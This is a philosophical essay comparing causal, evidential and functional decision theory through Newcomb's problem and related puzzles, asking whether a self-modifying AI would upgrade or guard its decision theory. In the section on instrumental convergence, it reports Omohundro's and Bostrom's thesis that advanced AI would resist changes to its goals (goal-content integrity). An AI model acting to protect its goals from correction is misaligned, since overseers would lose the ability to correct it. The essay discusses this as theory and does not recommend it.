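# Is a Decision Theory Something an Agent Would Upgrade or a Standard It Would Keep?

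## What a decision theory is, and two ways to classify it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. *A* decision theory is a rule that ranks an agent's options, given its beliefs and goals. Philosophers have proposed several such rules and have disagreed for more than half a century about which is correct. The rules give the same result in most everyday situations, so a person who switches from one to another may hardly notice a difference.

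An advanced AI system that could inspect and replace any part of the code that produces its choices would face this question more directly. Researchers who have thought about such systems mostly expect them to keep their goals and improve their reasoning. It is unclear whether such a system would replace its decision theory with a better one, as it would replace a slow search algorithm, or guard it as it would guard its goals. Even calling one decision theory "better" than another is awkward, because one seems to need a decision theory already to make that judgment (the circularity objection).

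### Beliefs, goals and the rule between them

An agent's beliefs, in this literature, are probabilities: numbers for how likely the various states of the world are. Its goals take the form of a utility function, which attaches a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Neither of these settles what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call the missing part a decision function, meaning a collection of rules and methods that takes in beliefs and goals and selects an action. (They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, and it argues for the theory in its title.)

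An agent may take an umbrella if its weather forecast changes, or leave the umbrella at home on the same forecast if it comes to like rain. Changing the agent's decision theory changes neither the forecast nor the liking. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, who held that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and do not compete as theories of value.

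If Joyce is right, a decision theory is not itself a goal. But an agent might still have reason to protect its decision theory if losing it would lead the agent to act in ways it now ranks as bad.

### One formula, three probabilities

Most of the argument concerns causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes CDT as the decision theory that contemporary philosophers most commonly accept. Arbital is an online encyclopedia that favours FDT and its relatives.

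All three theories have the same basic shape. To rank an act, one takes each outcome that might follow, multiplies its utility by a probability, and adds up the products. The act with the highest total comes first. With a for the act, x for an outcome, U(x) for its utility and Σ for the sum over all outcomes, the three rules are:

- EDT: value of a = Σ P(x | a) × U(x)
- CDT: value of a = Σ P(x | do(a)) × U(x)
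- FDT: value of a = Σ P(x | do(procedure outputs a)) × U(x)

The utilities are the same in every line, and so is the arithmetic. Only the probability differs.

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, where P(x | a) is how likely x is if one learns that the agent does a. EDT therefore ranks an act by the outcomes one would expect after learning that the agent does it. Anything the act is evidence about enters the sum, including events from long before the act.

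CDT ranks an act by the outcomes it is expected to cause. The "do" in its formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causation as a graph of variables joined by arrows. To compute P(x | do(a)), one sets the act to a, recalculates the variables downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the act and some earlier event share a common cause, the calculation ignores the resulting correlation between them.

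Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up either a 1-dollar bill or a 100-dollar bill. If we learn that she picked up the 1, we may infer that she had a good reason; perhaps someone nearby is buying 1-dollar bills for 1,000 dollars each. But if we hold her surroundings fixed and change only which bill she takes, taking the 1 leaves her 99 dollars poorer than taking the 100. Defenders of CDT and FDT think the second way of imagining the act should guide choice.

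Like CDT, FDT works by setting a variable by hand, but it sets the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than the agent's physical act. It then ranks each possible output by what follows if the procedure gives that output wherever it is run or predicted. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048. Neither causes the other to show it, yet it would be odd to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an accurate model of an agent like the second calculator, so when we imagine the agent's answer changing, we should imagine the model's answer changing too.

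FDT's own proponents acknowledge that it is less complete than its rivals. Filling in its probability term requires a map of everything that depends on the procedure's output. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal map from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for logical dependence, which they called perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. FDT also has a conceptual difficulty, because a fixed procedure with a fixed input has only one possible output. Imagining a different output is like imagining a different sum for 6,288 + 1,048. An agent considering FDT would have to fill these gaps before installing it, whereas the other two formulas require only probabilities and, for CDT, a causal graph.

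The three totals are equal whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it. Taking an umbrella roughly fits this condition. The totals differ when other agents predict the chooser or reason as she does. Arbital gives voting as a possible everyday example. If many people decide whether to vote by similar reasoning, FDT treats their votes as changing together, while CDT counts only the agent's own vote.

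Such a formula can also serve as a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose, or as an evaluative standard, which is what makes a choice right or rational whether or not anyone consults it when choosing. An agent could in principle choose by one rule and judge the results by another, so "replacing a decision theory" can mean replacing the procedure or the standard.

### Newcomb's problem

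The standard case for separating these theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only box B or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the 1,000,000 dollars in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

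If we measure utility in dollars and let p be the agent's credence that the million is in box B, the three sums are as follows.

| Rule | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | One box |
| CDT | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | Both |
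| FDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | One box |

For an EDT agent, the choice between taking one box and taking both is strong evidence of whether the million is there, with one-boxing indicating that it is. Yudkowsky and Soares in one place give the value of one-boxing under EDT as 999,000, but it should be 990,000, which is 99 per cent of a million. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

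EDT requires the agent to be uncertain about what it will do. If an agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero, probabilities conditional on one-boxing are undefined, so the agent cannot work out what to expect on learning that it has one-boxed.

A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot affect the prediction, so p must be the same in both columns. Taking both boxes is therefore worth exactly 1,000 dollars more, whatever p is. If p is one half, the expected payoffs are 501,000 dollars for two boxes and 500,000 for one; if p is one in a hundred, they are 11,000 and 10,000. A CDT agent that understands its own reasoning will also see that the predictor has probably foreseen its choice, so it will expect box B to be empty. It still takes both boxes and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

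FDT yields the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor made her forecast by modelling how the agent decides, so the forecast depends on what the agent's decision procedure outputs. If the procedure outputs "one box", the million is very probably there, and if it outputs "both", the million is very probably missing.

Another stock example, the smoking lesion, shows that FDT and EDT do not always agree. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because abstaining cannot remove the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and would be there whatever the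 agent's decision procedure produced.

Some philosophers have refined EDT so that its followers smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same refinements make those followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT is therefore a third position, and an agent that moved to it from either older theory would act differently in at least one of these two cases.

One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, but that does not settle the matter. The circularity objection targets this comparison, since a defender of CDT will say that the two kinds of agent were never offered the same sums.

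### Choosing a policy before the evidence

The theories also differ over what an agent should do with information that arrives before it acts. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before some or all of its evidence came in. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each possible observation. The usual illustration is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city for 1,000 dollars, payable on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent means to pay. Being left behind is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT, applied at that point, both favour keeping the money. In the desert, however, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 10,990 dollars (a 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance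 of being left behind), against 990,000 for a policy of refusing. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it can see that it is already safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT whose procedure selects policies instead of single acts, and Arbital identifies this as the feature that makes FDT updateless. An agent could select policies without adopting the rest of FDT, by evaluating them with the evidential sum or the causal sum. It could also set aside all of its evidence or only the most recent part. A self-modifying agent would therefore have at least two choices to consider: which probability to use, and how much of its evidence to include in the calculation.

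### Kept like a goal or upgraded like an algorithm

The two models for classifying a decision theory come from work on what advanced AI systems would tend to do regardless of what their designers wanted. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals because these help achieve almost any final goal. Two of his examples serve as the models here. Goal-content integrity is the supposed tendency of an agent to keep its present final goals from being changed, because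 a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Cognitive enhancement is the supposed tendency of an agent to improve its own reasoning, because better reasoning serves almost any goal.

The contrast is clearest in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a 2008 talk that considers how a system would evaluate possible changes to its own software. The system has a strong reason to adopt a more efficient algorithm, which would improve its performance for the rest of its existence. It also has a strong reason to avoid a change that subtly alters its goals, because that could make it behave badly, as judged by its current goals, for just as long. The system reaches both conclusions by predicting the future each change would produce and scoring that future by the goals it has now.

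Both tendencies have exceptions. Bostrom describes situations in which an agent would change its own goals and others in which extra intelligence would not be worth acquiring. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* directly challenges the expectation of self-improvement, arguing that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts assume. Still, these tendencies are the accepted defaults, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) includes self-improvement and goal-preservation in its short list of common instrumental goals.

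Neither that list nor Bostrom's has a separate entry for decision theories, which could arguably go under either heading. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A decision theory is a rule for choosing acts based on beliefs and goals, which sounds like part of that skill. If it is, changing the rule would be a form of cognitive enhancement. But an agent will assess a proposed new rule using the rule it already has. In that respect a decision theory resembles a final goal, since an agent also judges a proposed change of goals by the goals it already has.

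The two classifications lead to different predictions, at least for agents that can rewrite themselves at will. Suppose a CDT agent, an EDT agent and an FDT agent can each install any decision theory they like. If a decision theory is like a protected value, each agent will keep the one it started with and resist attempts to replace it. Their designers' early choices of theory would therefore last, and the three agents would continue to differ.

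If a decision theory is like a capability, agents of every kind would move towards the same one, regardless of their final goals and the theory they began with. Similarly, an agent that wants to win at chess and an agent that wants to make paperclips can agree on which of two search algorithms is faster, and each has a reason to install the faster one. This requires more than a willingness to change. If the CDT agent and the EDT agent abandoned their rules for different successors, neither would be guarding its decision theory as it guards its goals, but they would not be improving in a common direction.

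## Why "the theory that wins" is not a neutral test

One obvious way to choose between decision theories is to see which theory's followers do best. If that test were neutral, a CDT agent and an EDT agent could both run it, agree on the result and adopt the winning theory. A decision theory would then look like a capability. Newcomb's problem seems to provide such a test.

### The argument from winning

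The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Instrumental rationality is about achieving one's goals, so a decision theory is better the further it advances the goals of the agents who follow it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, where the agents want only money, those who take one box end up richer than those who take both.
3. Therefore, at least in Newcomb's problem, a theory that favours one box is better than a theory that favours two.

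Philosophers know this argument by the taunt "why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, used as the title of a 1981 paper.

Yudkowsky and Soares give it a more ambitious form. They hold that utility has primacy, so a principle of choice has to answer for what its followers get, however sensible it sounds. Their measure is "utility achieved", meaning the average utility we would expect an agent to attain if it faced a dilemma repeatedly. They then imagine an agent that faces Newcomb's problem and afterwards the smoking lesion. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, a CDT agent averages 11,000 dollars from the boxes and 1,000 from smoking. An EDT agent averages 990,000 from the boxes and nothing from smoking, because it abstains. An FDT agent gets both the 990,000 and the 1,000. (All three have the same prospect of avoiding cancer.)

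On this measure, FDT beats both older theories, CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a person could do better than either by following CDT on some days and EDT on the rest, which they take as a sign that neither is the right account of rationality.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently take one box and also smoke. In both cases, something the act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the act determines only whether it gets an extra thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor, unlike a lesion, reasons about the agent. They add that even a CDT agent, if it could bind itself in advance, would commit to taking one box before the predictor made her forecast but would refuse to commit to not smoking.

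One can therefore accept the argument from winning without accepting EDT. Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news", or choosing acts because they would be good news. *EDT and the Ostrich* endorses the accusation but denies that Newcomb's problem proves it, since FDT also recommends taking one box, without managing the news.

### What the two-boxers answer

Two-boxers can grant both premises and still reject the conclusion. They say one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because of how they chose. Gibbard and Harper gave this reply in 1978, and Lewis repeated it in 1981. Wolfgang Schwarz works through the figures in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post with the same title as Lewis's paper. A one-boxer who leaves with 1,000,000 dollars could have had 1,001,000, since the money was already in the opaque box when she chose.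 A two-boxer who leaves with 1,000 dollars faced an empty opaque box and would have left with nothing if he had taken only that one. Whatever the opaque box held, each of them stood to get 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

Schwarz points out that people who fly first class are mostly richer than people who fly economy, and anyone with the fare can choose a first-class seat, but buying one doesn't make them rich. In another of Schwarz's examples, a dinner host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT in the past, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The first group will eat better, but this is not evidence for CDT.

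A commenter on *rationality is systematized winning*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, similarly qualified the slogan in its title. The commenter said that rational people win when conditions are fair or the unfairness is random, but can't be expected to keep winning when the unfairness is aimed at them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always construct a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does badly almost everywhere, but it would do very well if a predictor rewarded its followers and punished everyone else. They deny that Newcomb's problem is like this. We already know from other cases that alphabetical decision theory is bad, so "the problem rewards irrationality" is a reasonable explanation of its one success. Explaining the success of a new theory such as FDT in the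 same way assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that choice, whereas Schwarz's host serves people according to the theory they endorse.

*Why one-box?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, treats the disagreement as one about which winnings to credit to a decision. Its two-boxer accepts that rationality is about winning, that one-boxing agents win, and even that one should adopt a theory that recommends one-boxing in every Newcomb's problem where the prediction has not yet been made. But she credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. In her view, the rest of the one-boxer's money is due to the kind of agent the one-boxer was when the predictor examined her, which no choice can now change.

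A commenter on the dialogue objected that two-boxers would give up two-boxing if the prize were their daughter's life instead of a million dollars. Its author replied that the daughter would die because of what her parent was like at the time of the prediction, which the parent can no longer change. Raising the stakes makes two-boxing harder to bear, but it adds no premise that a two-boxer has to accept.

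Wolfgang Spohn, a causal decision theorist, became dissatisfied with the standard reply. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he recalls that he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976, when he worked out his own version of CDT. Decades later, the reply sounded "self-pitying" and "just wrong" to him, and he thought that rationality that complains about rewards for irrationality must be poor rationality.

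Spohn kept CDT but changed the causal graph it is applied to. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has a variable for the act of taking the boxes and no arrow from that act to the prediction. Spohn adds a separate variable for the decision, meaning the whole state of belief, desire and intention that leads to the act. If that state formed early enough, it caused both the prediction and the act. Choosing between possible decisions by their ordinary causal effects then favours taking one box.

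Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that will make them sick for a few hours. The scientist pays for the intention, whether or not the person drinks. Someone who decides before midnight to drink causes both the reading on the scientist's scanner, which detects her intention, and her later drinking. Newcomb's problem fits less well, because the agent may hear of it only when the boxes are already full or empty. Spohn therefore has to hold that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Still, his proposal means that two people who both count only causal effects can disagree about Newcomb's problem, depending on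 whether they evaluate the decision or the later act.

### The circularity objection

When we say that a theory does better in some problem, we compare what its follower got with what she would have got otherwise. We can observe what she got, but the alternative never happened, so whoever makes the comparison has to work out what it would have been, and decision theories disagree about how to do that. Any measure of which theory does better therefore already assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is known as the circularity objection.

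We can see this by scoring one agent twice. Suppose she has taken only box B and has not yet opened it. As before, p is her credence, in the causal calculation, that the million is inside.

| Comparison | Value of what she did | Value of taking both | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT's | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | −1,000 |
| EDT's | 990,000 | 11,000 | +979,000 |

With the contents of the box held fixed, as CDT requires, the one-boxer has given up 1,000 dollars. On EDT's comparison she is 979,000 dollars ahead, because taking both boxes would have been strong evidence of an empty box. A two-boxer gets the same scores with the signs reversed. We can't determine which comparison to use by learning more about how much money the two agents took home.

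The payoffs specify what each outcome is worth, but they don't settle how well an agent did by choosing as she did. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get 1,000,000 dollars each if both cooperate and 1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Everyone agrees on these four outcomes, but to judge how well the agent did by cooperating, we have to choose another outcome to compare with mutual cooperation. She gained 999,000 dollars compared with mutual defection, but lost 1,000 compared with defecting while her twin still cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same reversal in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma whose players tend to act alike. With the same payoffs, cooperation is the better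 act if we use conditional probabilities, and defection is better if we use causal ones.

### Counting winners

A defender of the argument from winning might try to do without the "otherwise" by comparing the average payoffs of many agents who face Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in this spirit in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the book Schwarz's post discusses. He agrees that taking both boxes is best whatever they hold, but he thinks this "looks beside the point". In his view, causal decision theorists merely have an intuition that it matters what would have happened had they acted differently, and they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such considerations do better.

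Schwarz replies that evidential decision theorists have a bare intuition of their own, and that they give up a guaranteed 1,000 dollars for it. He also describes a bet, taken from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which EDT does worse on average. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees pays 1 dollar if they win and loses 2 if they don't, while a bet on the Red Sox pays 2 if they win and loses 1 if they don't. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. The Red Sox then look better whatever it hears, because a winning bet on them pays 2 dollars rather than 1 and a losing bet loses 1 rather than 2. So an EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a CDT agent, on Schwarz's account, bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

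Ahmed answers that a theory fares badly only if its followers do *foreseeably* worse, given what they know when they choose. An agent who already knows it will win its bet can foresee more money from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz accepts that this protects EDT, but points out that it does so by scoring each choice with the agent's conditional probabilities at the time, just as EDT does. An argument for EDT that relies on this sense of "foreseeable" therefore assumes EDT.

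Counting winners also requires deciding which agents to group together. Comparing two groups is informative about their choices only if both faced the same choice, and Schwarz shows that each side has a different view of what counts as the same choice. The differences are clearer in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. CDT and EDT agents then take both boxes and usually find one empty, while FDT agents leave the thousand and usually find the million.

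| Agents face the same choice if they share | Who does better in Newcomb's problem | Who does better when both boxes are transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general description of the set-up (roughly FDT's approach) | One-boxers | One-boxers |
| Their information when choosing (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Every relevant fact outside their control (Schwarz) | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |

The rows match the choices of FDT, EDT and CDT, in that order, so each theory wins by the count its own supporters would use. Ahmed complains that nobody can justify the causal way of grouping agents without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, and says the same of Ahmed's grouping and of whatever grouping FDT's supporters prefer, though he is not sure what that is. Schwarz had already objected in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares, that whether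 FDT agents "win" depends partly on how one measures performance.

### Whether a metric could settle it

Caspar Oesterheld generalised the point in a 2018 post on performance metrics for CDT and EDT. He observed that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem, and suggested that finding one may be "decision theory-complete", meaning that choosing a metric would probably be no easier than choosing a theory. He also thought it fairly simple to convert a plausible metric into a plausible theory.

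One can turn a metric for acts into a theory that favours whichever act scores highest, and one can use a theory's expected value as a metric. So someone who proposes to judge theories by how much their followers gain relative to other acts, with the past held fixed, has in effect proposed CDT. Oesterheld presented his suggestion as plausible and did not claim to have proved it. It does not rule out someone finding a metric that all sides accept for independent reasons.

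The comparison with search algorithms therefore looks less apt. Two agents can agree on which of two chess programs is faster because they agree on what would have happened if the other program had been running on the same machine. CDT, EDT and FDT all imply the same answer to that question, so measuring speed does not favor any of them. They diverge when the choice of program, or of act, is correlated with something it does not cause.

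Judging by track record does not avoid the difficulty either. Consider an agent with no decision theory that keeps a running average of its payoff from each act and repeats whichever act has the best average. After many rounds of Newcomb's problem, in which it has tried both acts and the predictor has usually foreseen them, its averages will be close to 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so it will settle on one-boxing. But these averages estimate how much money to expect given each act, which is the quantity EDT maximises. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld 2018) shows that adopting such a learning procedure results in EDT. A CDT agent looking at the same records would say that the learner has mistaken the contents of the boxes for an effect of its own choices.

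### Precise meanings of "winning"

Perhaps the trouble comes from leaving "winning" vague. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) wrote *Winning isn't enough* in response to a feeling among their fellow AI safety researchers that one can choose between CDT, EDT and FDT's relatives by picking whichever gets the most utility. They examine several things "winning" could mean, for theories of belief as well as theories of choice, and conclude that each precise meaning either permits too much or depends on a substantive assumption that must come from somewhere other than winning.

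One candidate definition of winning is avoiding sure losses. If an agent breaks certain rules of probability and preference, a bookmaker can sell it a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Theorems of this kind are a standard argument for Bayesian rationality, in which an agent has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that the theorems show only that an agent safe from sure losses behaves *as if* it had some set of probabilities. They do not show which probabilities are right, or that the agent must calculate with any. An agent can work with ranges of probability, choose among the plans those ranges permit, and still avoid sure losses. Many ways of deciding therefore count as winning in this sense.

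Another candidate is good performance in the long run. Some learning methods are guaranteed to shrink the gap between the agent's results and the best available results towards zero as evidence accumulates. The guarantee assumes that the agent can observe the outcomes it cares about and can always try again. Neither assumption holds for the decisions that concern Clifton and DiGiovanni, such as whether to try an intervention on an advanced AI system in the hope of preventing a catastrophe.

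A third proposal is to do what has worked before. Even if we can tell what has worked, past success is a reason for confidence only if whatever produced it is still operating. "Go with your gut" may be good advice for judging people's characters but bad advice for the stock market, and we know this because we have beliefs about how intuition works. We can't justify those beliefs solely by the past success of our ways of forming beliefs, because that justification would never end. Decision theory faces a further difficulty, since by Oesterheld's result an agent that repeats what has worked is already following EDT.

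Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when it gives the intuitively right answer in a test case. An agent that finds it obvious that one should not pay a certain kind of blackmailer may count CDT's refusal to pay as a win over EDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that the agent is then judging the theories by its intuition, and that nobody has measured any outcomes.

Several readers asked who held the view under attack. One said he knew of nobody, on the forum or in academic philosophy, who thinks that avoiding sure losses is enough to tell an agent what to do. The authors replied that they had only called it a widely used way of *arguing* for norms, and conceded that they should have cited examples. A reader who had discussed the piece with them said it grew out of the common conviction that one-boxing is objectively better "because you simply obtain more money". Another reader complained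 that the article never defined winning, and that a loose sense of the word might include fitting the evidence or taking good advice. The authors answered that the missing definition was part of the problem they were describing. This is a fair answer, although a survey of some precise meanings cannot rule out a better one that nobody has proposed yet.

Another objection in the comments was that, in Newcomb's problem, an option that looks worse in every situation can still win if choosing it keeps the bad situations from arising. In the transparent version, an agent disposed to leave the thousand behind will rarely find itself looking at an empty box. On this view, when we talk about winning we should ask which possibilities are real, and the usual payoff table includes some that are not. This explains well why FDT's supporters find one-boxing compelling. But a CDT agent who can see that the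 box is empty will insist that this possibility is as real as any, so the two sides must agree on which possibilities count before they can agree on who is winning.

Clifton and DiGiovanni infer that anyone choosing between theories also needs principles whose support does not come from performance.

### Does it follow that no theory is better?

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about which decision theory is better. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, likens disputes between CDT and EDT to disputes about the best programming language, not to disputes about the chemical structure of benzene. The post lists eight precise questions that someone asking which theory is better might mean, and argues that they have different answers.

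If we ask which choice would pay more if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, the answer is taking both boxes, because the predictor did not foresee the miracle and the contents of the box no longer match the choice. If we ask whether actual agents do better when their choices more often agree with CDT or with EDT, one-boxing and EDT come out ahead. We could also ask what would happen if the miracle had occurred earlier, when the agent's make-up was determined, or which programmers produce the most successful agents. Some of these answers depend on the problems the agents will meet, since a predictor could punish anyone who applies a particular theory, or anyone whose programmer believed in it. The author thinks that once we have fully specified the question, there is nothing left to debate.

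The post also argues that Newcomb's problem strains our ordinary idea of a choice, because we must treat the agent as free to take one box or two while assuming that the predictor already knows which it will take. It gives the analogy of a man who has fallen from the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating decision theory" would recommend that he drift gently to the ground. That would be an excellent outcome, but recommending it doesn't count in the theory's favor, because floating is not one of his options. A commenter replied that someone who could float should do so, and that the lack of that option is not a fault in the decision theory.

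The author claims to have made a strong initial case for anti-realism, not to have proved it. The circularity objection cannot complete the proof by itself, because it shows only that the argument from winning begs the question, and an argument that begs the question can still have a true conclusion. Schwarz takes roughly this position about his own view. He still thinks two-boxing is rational but admits that he has no neutral way to justify the comparison behind it.

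The lack of a neutral measure shows that there is no fact about which theory is better only if such a fact would need a neutral measure to establish it. That requirement is doubtful, because it would rule out too much in other areas. Clifton and DiGiovanni note that we cannot defend Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, by its past success, because we would already be relying on it to expect that success to continue. Few people conclude from this that a simple hypothesis is no more credible than a needlessly complicated one that fits the same data. Clifton and DiGiovanni take no firm stand on realism. They allow that "in some sense, probably, anything goes", but think we can still reflect on which principles are most compelling, as we do in ethics.

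Listing eight questions doesn't show that all eight are equally good. Perhaps only one of them asks for the comparison that is relevant when an agent is deciding what to do, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which one. The anti-realist may be right that nothing settles this disagreement, but the list of questions doesn't show that.

One commenter on the post compared decision theory to the classification of materials before modern chemistry. People had many rough systems, each useful for something, and it might have seemed that none could be best. Then chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful than the rest, and the commenter suggested that recent progress in decision theory gives reason to hope for something similar. Another commenter replied that the comparison works only if decision theory aims to build useful agents or make good predictions. Many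 decision theorists argue as though there were an independent fact about what is rational, this commenter said, and a theory's usefulness would not establish that.

The objection is also limited to cases where the theories disagree about the "otherwise", and they often agree. In the earlier choice between a 1-dollar bill and a 100-dollar bill, if nothing else depends on or is correlated with what the agent takes, every comparison in this section counts against a rule that picks the smaller bill. CDT, EDT and FDT agents could all reject that rule because of its results, and an anti-realist could consistently call it worse. But such results would not lead a CDT agent and an EDT agent to the same successor, because the results do not distinguish CDT from EDT.

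## Attempts to build a fair measure of success

CDT and EDT agents cannot settle their dispute by comparing winnings, because they disagree about what each agent would have won by choosing differently (the circularity objection). One response is to specify exactly what a test should vary and hold fixed, since people who disagree about Newcomb's problem might still agree on how to run a good experiment.

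### Testing a theory like a drug

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers. A researcher gives a drug to some patients, keeps other factors the same, and sees how the patients fare, rather than deriving the drug from axioms. Greene would judge decision theories by their results too, but his experiments are imaginary, and he works out their results from the description of the problem.

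He finds a precedent in the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Orthodox game theory offers no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it answer at random and match half the time. Real players do much better because a large majority say heads. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is a rational rule, however people justify it.

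Philosophers usually define a decision problem by what the agent believes, however, and it is unclear how to experiment on a belief. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but it doesn't follow that the predictor is any good, or that one-boxers end up rich. Greene deals with this in three steps:

1. Describe the agent's epistemic position, meaning everything she believes that bears on the decision, including her probabilities and her view of what causes what.
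2. Build an idealised experiment, which is a situation where those beliefs are accurate. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the predictor has foreseen her choice, the predictor in the experiment is right 99 per cent of the time.
3. Work out the average payoff for different choices, or for different kinds of chooser.

According to Greene, philosophers already do this whenever they say that one-boxers tend to be richer. But the last step leaves open what the experimenter should vary (the independent variable), and the result in Newcomb's problem depends on that choice.

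Greene uses a version of the problem from James Joyce. On a Friday, a psychologist predicts whether a woman will accept a 1,000-dollar bill that he will offer her on Monday. He puts 1,000,000 dollars in her bank account if he predicts that she will refuse, and nothing if he predicts that she will accept. If we vary her act and hold fixed everything the act does not cause, her bank balance stays the same, and accepting makes her 1,000 dollars richer. If we vary her decision theory instead, the psychologist's prediction changes with it. People whose theory favours refusing tend to get 1,000,000 dollars, and people whose theory favours accepting tend to get 1,000.

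Greene also describes an evidential experiment, which varies acts but holds fixed only those things the act is not evidence about.

| What the experimenter varies | What she holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts | Everything the act does not cause | Two boxes, by 1,000 dollars | Two boxes, by 1,000 dollars |
| Acts | Only what the act is not evidence about | One box | Two boxes |
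| Decision theories | Everything the theory does not cause | One box, about 1,000,000 dollars against 1,000 | One box, about 1,000,000 dollars against 1,000 |

On this analysis, one-boxers and two-boxers can define expected utility the same way. Someone who counts only causal effects can still favour one box if she counts the effects of having a theory rather than those of an act.

Greene varies theories because he thinks it would be odd if an agent's rationality hindered her as false beliefs and bad luck do. In his view, the most rational agents are those who do best once we equalise everyone's goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He advises philosophers who prefer to vary acts to accept that rational agents will sometimes end up worse off. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he denies that the predictor rewards irrationality.

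A two-boxer can accept that Greene's experiment on theories shows which theory the woman should have on Friday, but deny that it shows what she should do on Monday. Greene has made the disagreement more precise, but a two-boxer needs a further reason to accept that the value of having a theory determines which act is rational.

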